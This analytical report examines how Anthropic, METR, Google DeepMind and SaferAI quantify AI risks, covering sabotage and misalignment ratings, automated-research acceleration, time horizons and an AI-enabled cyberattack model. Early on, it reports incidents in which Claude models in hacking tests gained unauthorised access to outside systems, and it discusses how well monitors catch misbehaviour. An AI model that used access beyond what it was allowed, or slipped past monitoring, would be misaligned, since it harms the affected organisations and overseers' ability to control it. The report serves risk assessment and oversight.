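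Anthropic has numbers for parts of the chain. It runs its automated monitors on examples of misbehaviour and measures how many they catch. These catch rates are results at the measurement layer, whereas the formula requires the fraction of real harm that would be mitigated. How well the rates predict that fraction depends on how closely the examples resemble what a misaligned model would do. The rates could still be a starting point for a range, but Anthropic gives a verbal estimate, "likely to be mitigated", based partly on them.

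### Why Anthropic settled on "low"

Anthropic's claims, taken at face value, would make covered risk "very low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" that designation, but it rated the overall risk "low" because its uncertainty had grown. SiliconANGLE's news report *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

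Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

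The incidents matter to the formula because they went unnoticed until someone looked, a problem outside Claim 1, which concerns what a model can hide. Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic noticed them only after incidents at OpenAI had prompted a review. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated in February partly on the grounds that its predecessors had shown no significant warning signs. The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence if serious events can go unnoticed for months, even when the models involved aren't good at hiding them.

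After this adjustment, it is not obvious whether "low" is an upper bound, meaning that the risk is at most low. Anthropic's cautious tone fits that reading, but Anthropic does not describe "low" as an upper bound. Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is at least low, but leans towards "medium".

"Low" could instead describe an average that accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong, in which case greater uncertainty would be a sound reason to raise the rating from "very low". Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year if Anthropic's argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is badly wrong. An assessor who is 99% confident in the argument should put the risk at about 1 in 50,000. At 90% confidence, the figure is about 1 in 9,200, more than five times higher, although the argument and the risk if it holds are unchanged. But on this reading the evidence no longer supports "very low", because doubt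 about the argument is part of the evidence. Anthropic seems to use one word for what the argument implies and another for what it is prepared to conclude.

"Low" is therefore probably best classed as a verbal estimate with a safety margin of unknown size. That puts it at level 3 of Paté-Cornell's scale, with some of the caution of level 2 but no stated bound. It resembles OpenAI's precautionary "High" classification, except that moving to "High" triggers particular safeguards.

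The margin may not have been necessary. A sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest term, and Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that this rating keeps the total from being "very low", whatever the covered risk is. If the formula had used numbers, Anthropic's staff would have found this when they added the terms.

The August document also doesn't use "low" consistently. Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons, which it also rates "low", span a factor of 400. Constantin reports that its rating for known weapons became "low" only after Anthropic found a fault in its safeguards. A reader can therefore learn very little from comparing the ratings. Even if "low" did have a consistent meaning, the risk from misalignment could be anywhere in the range for novel weapons.

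### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed each of the three main assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also published its February analysis of Opus 4.6 separately, in nearly identical form, and METR reviewed two versions of it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

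The October 2026 review is the most critical. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their work as relatively lightweight, also agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the August document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests.

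The reviewers accept the formula's product, the overall risk, but not the estimates of the factors multiplied to get it. The table uses invented figures to show how two assessors can agree completely about the risk from today's models and disagree about the risk from the next ones. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Probability | Harm | Fraction unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts alignment and safeguards | 1% | 10 | 20% | 0.02 |
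| Assessor who relies on limited capability | 10% | 0.4 | 50% | 0.02 |
| The second assessor, once models can do 10 units of harm | 10% | 10 | 50% | 0.5 |

For the second assessor, the risk rises 25-fold once limited capability no longer keeps it low. If both assessors report only "low", the reader cannot see this increase, which is what a company planning its next model most needs to know. The contrast with Anthropic is only partial, because in February Anthropic also wrote that the limits of the model's abilities played a central role in many of its arguments. But its August case relies heavily on misalignment being improbable, and METR's reviewers did not find the argument for this convincing.

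METR's verdict on another part of the August document was also mixed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also uses words in its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states its conclusions in words. METR was independent of all four companies, so commercial caution is unlikely to be the whole reason Anthropic does the same. Part of the reason is probably the one Anthropic gave in 2025, that nobody yet understands these routes to harm well enough to agree on a number.

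## Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind on automated AI research: point estimates near a threshold

Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk uses words instead of numbers, but the company does give numbers for the related risk that AI models will speed up the development of better AI models until safeguards can't keep pace. AI companies publish more figures on this risk than on any other. Several of Anthropic's figures are close to a limit the company set for itself, where a single best estimate is least useful.

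### A doubling as an early warning

One condition for crossing Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. The doubling has to come from automation, so doubling the pace by hiring more researchers or buying more chips would not count.

METR calls this Anthropic's "early warning threshold". When a company doubles its pace, a year of progress at the old rate takes six months, so the company has half as long to test each advance and prepare for the next. Doubling the pace is not itself a catastrophe, and the company may still depend on its researchers for most important decisions. But the warning has to come before full automation because little time may remain afterwards.

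AI can double the pace of research without replacing the researchers. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI works five times as fast as human researchers, it has to take over 62.5% of the work to double the pace of research. If it finishes its share instantly, it only has to take over half.

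Anthropic reworded the threshold before its August 2026 report. Mowshowitz finds the new version harder to parse but acceptable. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Developers are most tempted to do this when the estimate is near the threshold.

### The capability index and its trend line

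Anthropic tracks progress with the AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic includes some internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), relays scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, which only Anthropic uses. These are point estimates, and the two decimal places make them look more exact than they probably are. Mowshowitz estimates that the 1.5-point gap between the last two models represents about a month of progress, but without a range, nobody can tell whether a gap that small is real.

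For the threshold, the slope matters more than any one score. Anthropic fits a straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then compares them. The result depends heavily on where the second line starts. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the comparison for more than one starting point:

| Second line starts at | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Ratio |
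|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

This sensitivity analysis is informative because the ratio is just under 2 under one choice and more than 4 under the other. The higher figure deserves less weight because it depends largely on one jump of about 8 points in two months. By August the index was still rising faster than linearly, but Anthropic judged that this did not meet its policy's definition of a doubling.

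A ratio of slopes is also a doubtful measure of the pace of progress. Using it assumes that a point gained at 160 represents as much progress as one gained at 140. If recent points were 20% easier to gain, a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.6. The slope also includes progress from extra computing power and staff, which the threshold excludes.

### The diagnosis test and the judgement of staff

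CoBench, an internal test, measures how well a model diagnoses problems from Anthropic's own research. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic treats a score of 85% as a sign that a model could fully replace its research staff. 新智元 says 85% is the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers on the same test. If so, the reason for the cut-off is simply that it matches human performance.

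Mowshowitz and 新智元 report the scores as single percentages. If the test had 100 problems, sampling error could explain why Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, but not why Model 2 was 22 points below the cut-off. The larger doubt is whether 85% is the right cut-off. A model could match people at diagnosing problems and still be poor at deciding which experiments to run. A model could also double the speed of research while scoring far below the cut-off for substitution. If Model 2 took over 62.8% of all research work and did it five times as fast, the formula above would give a speed-up of 2.01. This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because a test score is not a share of work and people have to check the model's answers.

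The judgements of Anthropic's staff are even less precise. In August the company wrote that its models had not yet replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In some the model fabricated something or ignored a correction, and in others it skipped an easy check. Such examples are good evidence that a model isn't a full substitute for human researchers, but they don't show how often it fails or how much time it saves when it succeeds.

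In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", based partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey where nobody, or almost nobody, said yes.

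METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the danger from a large speed-up before that point. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, and kept that conclusion in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. With only the evidence in the original February report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

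### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests had "saturated", meaning they could no longer measure improvement. It also saw early signs of acceleration, which further lowered its confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

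METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

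The arithmetic supports METR. If the best estimate is 1.97, with lognormal uncertainty and a 90% range extending a factor of 1.3 either way (about 1.5 to 2.6), there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Even with a factor of only 1.1, the chance is 40%. Accounting for Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower these chances, but not to a level most people would describe as "not yet".

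Anthropic could have made a much fuller statement, because it had a central estimate, a view about the direction of the likely error, and a judgement that the threshold was within reach. It told the public only which side of the threshold the central estimate fell on. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in late September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A reader could combine this floor with the ceiling from the August statement to get a range of 1.5 to 2, but neither end has a probability, and the two refer to different months.

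In its November 2026 review, METR called the risk low but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published its own estimate on the same day. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About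 Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier pace | How METR expresses the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | A range of results, without probabilities |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
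| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval covers statistical error within one analysis, while the second row shows how the result varies with the choice of analysis. Those choices widen the range mostly at the low end, extending it to almost no acceleration, which the confidence interval appears to rule out. Quoting only "1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would make the finding look firmer than METR does.

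There are two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a poor starting point, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz notes that the main figure, Anthropic's recent estimate of about 1.7, rose to about 1.9 once METR included newer models that only Anthropic uses. People who see only released models would therefore tend to underestimate the pace.

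None of these ratios is quite the quantity in Anthropic's threshold. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and describes this as substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. An increase of 0.9 over the old pace, with 80% of it due to AI, gives a speed-up from AI of

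1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The total ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. If METR's confidence interval is treated as lognormal on each side of a median of 1.9, the total has a roughly 40% chance of exceeding 2 and about a 20% chance of exceeding 2.25.

Using the baseline in Anthropic's policy would raise the estimate instead. The policy refers to progress before AI assistance, but by 2024 and 2025 researchers were already using AI to write code. If that had made them 16% faster (an invented figure), the 1.72 would become 2.0 relative to a world without AI help. Under reasonable assumptions, Anthropic could therefore be on either side of its threshold. A yes-or-no answer can't convey this uncertainty, but a probability of having crossed the threshold would.

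Readers can replace 80% with 50% in this calculation and get 1.45, but they can't examine most of METR's reasons for choosing 80%. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted.

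The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR adds that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. METR's "about 2" is thus an informal expert judgement, which most of those who worked on the assessment shared, according to Brinsa. Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These lower expectations are a reason for some caution about METR's figure, but also a reason to think that people without inside access had too little information.

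This is among the fullest treatments of measurement uncertainty in any assessment of a frontier developer, but it does not extend to the risk itself. Neither Anthropic nor METR estimates how much a doubling raises the chance of a catastrophe, and both describe that risk as "low".

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

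The speed-up from AI may differ between the two companies. But "no significant speed-up" needs a range as much as "not yet by a factor of 2" does, because a noisy index could fail to detect a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3. Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure measures how independently the AI works, not how much time it saves, so a change that once took five hours and now takes five minutes of a person's steering would still count toward the 88%.

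The explanation for Argon's score, like METR's 80%, is a judgement about causes. Google DeepMind has since changed its account of the causes. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### Time horizons and two kinds of doubt

METR's best-known measure of progress shows how sampling error differs from doubt about the method. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives models many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

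ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Each doubling of t lowers the left side by b. The horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(a/b).

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the test had few long tasks. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model succeeds on most of the hardest tasks available, the results provide a lower bound on its ability but hardly limit how high it could be. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound and could not find one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably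 automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

More long tasks would narrow the interval. METR enlarged its test in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026), which is reassuring about sampling error because the set of tasks had changed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR kept the same statistical method, so this agreement doesn't test the curve.

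An October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs tested the method by changing its assumption about how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human. METR's curve assumes that difficulty increases as much from 8 hours to 16 as from 1 hour to 2. This need not be true, because a long task may contain many chances to go wrong or may just be repetitive.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, and nobody has tested it on longer tasks. The three assumptions below fit these results equally well.

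| Added difficulty per doubling beyond 8 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Twice as much as before | 12 hours |
| The same as before | 19 hours |
| Half as much as before | 45 hours |

Testing the model on a thousand more tasks of up to eight hours would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but would not help to choose between the figures. Changing the assumption while keeping the data fixed is a sensitivity analysis, which does not assign a probability to any of the three curves. To get a single distribution, an analyst would have to decide how plausible each curve is and take a weighted average.

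The assumption also affects the measured pace of progress. Suppose the best model a year earlier had a horizon of four hours. That figure is the same under all three assumptions, because they differ only beyond eight hours. The horizon would then have doubled 1.6 times in a year under the first assumption and 3.5 times under the last. If the previous pace was 1.6 doublings a year, the same test results would imply no acceleration under the first assumption and, under the last, more than the doubling of pace in Anthropic's threshold.

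## An outside model of AI-enabled cyberattacks with full distributions

METR estimated a range for how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, but did not estimate the harm that might follow. SaferAI, an outside group whose researchers brought Paté-Cornell's levels into the AI literature, published a model in December 2025 that estimates the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks in dollars a year, with a probability distribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to nine kinds of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works.

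The co-authors include people from Cisco, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, but nobody from a frontier AI developer. The model estimates what attackers would cost the world each year if they had unrestricted use of an AI with a given level of skill.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* says that few published risk models explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm, and develops one for worms, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. SaferAI's model is broader and includes harm from cybercrime, which developers tend to leave out. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events, whereas cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents.

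### Nine scenarios and four factors

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI uses RAND's scale of attackers, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. SaferAI dropped those that were unrealistic, historically uncommon or unlikely to benefit from AI, and settled on nine after consulting four cybersecurity experts. In three scenarios, individuals or very small groups commit invoice fraud, steal data for extortion or sell access to other criminals. In another three, organised gangs overload websites, hold small companies' data to ransom or do the same to large companies. In the last three, states sabotage small infrastructure, sabotage large infrastructure or conduct espionage.

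For each scenario, the model multiplies four risk factors:

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

"Actors" are the people or groups who carry out this type of attack, and "attempts" are the attacks each of them launches in a year. The chance of success is the probability that an attempt gets through every necessary step. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 stages, and leave out any that a given attack does not depend on. Damage is the victim's economic loss in US dollars.

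The model has three levels of AI capability. At baseline, attackers get no significant benefit from AI. The "current" level represents the best models of autumn 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted on one of the two benchmarks SaferAI uses. At the "saturated" level, an AI can reliably solve every task on both benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has since broken into a widely used browser and an operating system, so today's best models are probably closer to the "saturated" level than to the "current" one.

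### From a benchmark task to a probability

The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. SaferAI ranks the tasks in each by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench and a combination of four rankings made with a language model for BountyBench.

Experts then estimate how likely a given attacker is to succeed at a given step with an AI's help, assuming a particular task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. Their estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve that links AI capability to the attacker's chance of success. This curve is the inference layer, which developers usually describe with only a word such as "meaningful".

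For each question, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. SaferAI fits a probability distribution to these numbers. For probabilities, it uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1. For quantities such as the number of actors, it uses a related curve with a fixed lowest value a, peak m and highest value b, whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6. An expert's curve that runs from 4 gangs to 58 and peaks at 12 has an average of about 18, which is higher than the peak because the curve extends much further above 12 than below it.

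SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile, such as a malware analyst or a defender of company networks. The prompt for each one includes a statement that it has been overconfident in the past. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

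Placing a real AI on the scale requires an approximation, because no model solves every task up to some difficulty and fails all the harder ones. On BountyBench, the best system SaferAI knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

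### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to one that depends on it. Each box has a rule that gives its probabilities for each state of the boxes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark results at the top to the attack steps and the other risk factors.

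An invented example shows why the arrows matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI can solve a certain hard task. With such an AI, an attacker succeeds at each of nine steps 80% of the time, and otherwise 50% of the time. Each step on its own then has a 59% chance of success (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50%). Multiplying nine unrelated steps of 59% gives 0.9%. But the steps are related, because an AI that helps with one also helps with the others. Following the arrows gives

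0.3 × 0.8⁹ + 0.7 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 4.2%

which is almost five times as high. In its published results, SaferAI fixes the AI's capability at one of the three levels, so uncertainty about capability does not enter them.

The network contains too many distributions to combine with a formula, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo sampling. It picks one expert at random and draws a value for each risk factor from that expert's distributions. Multiplying these values gives one possible figure for the expected yearly loss. SaferAI repeats this 100,000 times for the ransomware scenario and sorts the results. The 5,000th lowest is the 5th percentile, and the 5,000th highest is the 95th.

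Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves some of the dependence between them. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and another expects 40 gangs with a 20% chance. If each gang tries once, the first expects 0.5 successes and the second 8, for an average of 4.25. If the expert were instead chosen separately for each value, half the draws would combine one expert's number of gangs with the other's success rate. The average would fall to about 3.1, and those mixed draws would represent a view that neither expert holds.

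### One scenario in full: ransomware against small businesses

In this scenario, gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, for a total of 128 successful attacks. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs, since only about 30% of victims pay a ransom. The baseline loss is therefore about $102 million a year.

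For the two AI levels, Murray and colleagues publish the most likely value and the 5th and 95th percentiles from the simulated experts.

| | Baseline | Current AI (autumn 2025) | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
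| Expected yearly loss | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The table's baseline column multiplies central estimates, while the other columns give the peak of a simulated distribution, so comparing them doesn't show that AI made attackers worse at their work and left the total loss unchanged. With current AI, the most likely success rates for the individual steps multiply to about 11%, but the simulated distribution for the whole attack peaks at 1.6%. The two differ so much because the steps' distributions are lopsided. The first step, for example, has a most likely success rate of 66%, and its true rate could plausibly be as low as 18% but can't be above 100%.

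Multiplying the central values in every column gives a like-for-like comparison, with about $260 million a year with current AI, roughly two and a half times the baseline, and $590 million at saturation, roughly six times the baseline. Most of the increase with current AI comes from the chance of success, which rises from 6.4% to 11%. Murray and colleagues prefer to compare the means of the simulated distributions and also find an increase in this scenario.

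The mean is well above the most likely value. A lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the current-AI result would have a median of about $124 million and a mean of about $450 million. A reader who took $103 million as the "best estimate" would understate the average loss by a factor of about four.

The nine human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two groups nearly agreed about the chance of success at each step but disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals may therefore be systematically too low. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates for comparison.

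### How the uncertainty changes with capability

Current AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud by amateurs. The exceptions are state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues give another reason, an artefact of the method. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises. In SaferAI's formula for quantities, a range of 1 to 100 with a best guess of 10 has an average of 23.5, while a range of 5 to 20 with a best guess of 11 has an average of 11.5.

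As AI capability rises from baseline to saturation, the distributions of expected loss become wider and flatter in almost every scenario. Part of this widening occurs because the estimates themselves are larger, since doubling every estimate would also double the spread in dollars. In the ransomware scenario, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows from about $1.7 billion at the current level to $2.9 billion at saturation. But the 95th percentile falls from about 200 times the 5th to 96 times, so the relative uncertainty in the simulated experts' estimates decreases.

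After adjusting for scale, Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' distributions had progressively heavier tails as capability rose, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. It makes sense for people to be less sure about abilities that nobody has yet seen, but the evidence that these experts were less sure comes from nine people and one scenario.

To find out where the uncertainty comes from, Murray and colleagues use the Borgonovo delta index. It measures how much the distribution of the total changes, on average, when someone learns the exact value of one factor:

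δ = ½ × average of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy

Here f(y) is the distribution of the loss before anyone knows the factor, and f(y | x) is the distribution once they know it is x. The index is 0 if knowing the factor doesn't change the distribution, and approaches 1 if knowing it determines the loss. Suppose a loss is equally likely to be high or low, and learning the number of gangs always shifts the odds to 90–10 one way or the other. The index is then ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Unlike a measure based on variance, the index reflects changes anywhere in the distribution.

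Murray and colleagues find that all four factors contribute to a similar degree to the distribution of the total. The published percentiles for ransomware roughly support this. If the factors are lognormal and independent, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss with current AI, the number of gangs for 27%, attempts for 16% and damage for 13%. Even if researchers knew the chance of success exactly, the 95th percentile of the loss would still be about 50 times the 5th. A developer therefore can't remove most of the uncertainty with better tests of hacking skill, because over half of it concerns how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how much damage each successful attack does.

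### Level 4 or level 5?

SaferAI's model gives each of its many inputs a distribution, but it falls short of level 5 because it represents only ignorance, and a level 5 analysis represents ignorance and chance separately. Each draw produces an expected yearly loss, the average over many imaginary years, and the published distribution describes how unsure the experts are about that average. Murray and colleagues say that all the randomness in their model is epistemic. They considered adding a second layer of sampling to simulate the luck of individual years within each draw, but omitted it for simplicity.

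A single risk curve, at level 4, would give the probability that the loss in a given year exceeds each amount. SaferAI's distribution is closer to such a curve when the type of attack is more common. With 128 successful ransomware attacks a year, chance variation mostly averages out and would typically change the yearly total by only about 10%. This is tiny compared with the distribution's range, which spans a factor of 200, so for this scenario the distribution is nearly a risk curve.

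For sabotage of infrastructure, expected and actual annual losses could differ greatly. An attack that succeeds once in 50 years and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. In 98% of years the actual loss is zero, and in most of the others it is $5 billion. A distribution centred on $100 million does not show this. The model is therefore best classed as level 4 for frequent crimes and as an incomplete level 4 for rare ones. Murray and colleagues say they aim to make claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". For rare attacks, this would require modelling how actual losses vary from year to year, which they left out.

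Developers usually put error bars on test scores and describe the risk with a word. SaferAI does the opposite, using distributions at the inference and risk layers but treating the AI's benchmark result as exactly known. It offers nothing yet at the decision layer, because Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

### Objections and the authors' replies

The model uses only nine experts, and each supplies 11% of the draws, so a single person can determine everything above the 95th percentile. Two experts gave answers that suggest mistakes. One put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline, and the other gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the consensus, as they should if they recognise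 that they may be wrong. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Murray and colleagues respond that a structured procedure limits individual bias, and that publishing the numbers lets others see exactly where they disagree.

SaferAI used simulated experts because human experts are scarce and slow. In tests, the simulated estimates generally changed sensibly when SaferAI made the attacker stronger or the target better defended. But the estimated help to attackers sometimes fell when the AI could solve a harder task, which shouldn't happen if that AI can also solve all the easier ones. Estimates also varied less across the five profiles than across the human experts. That might reflect real agreement, but all five profiles are the same language model with different instructions. Murray and colleagues call the method experimental and expect it to improve as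 language models become better forecasters.

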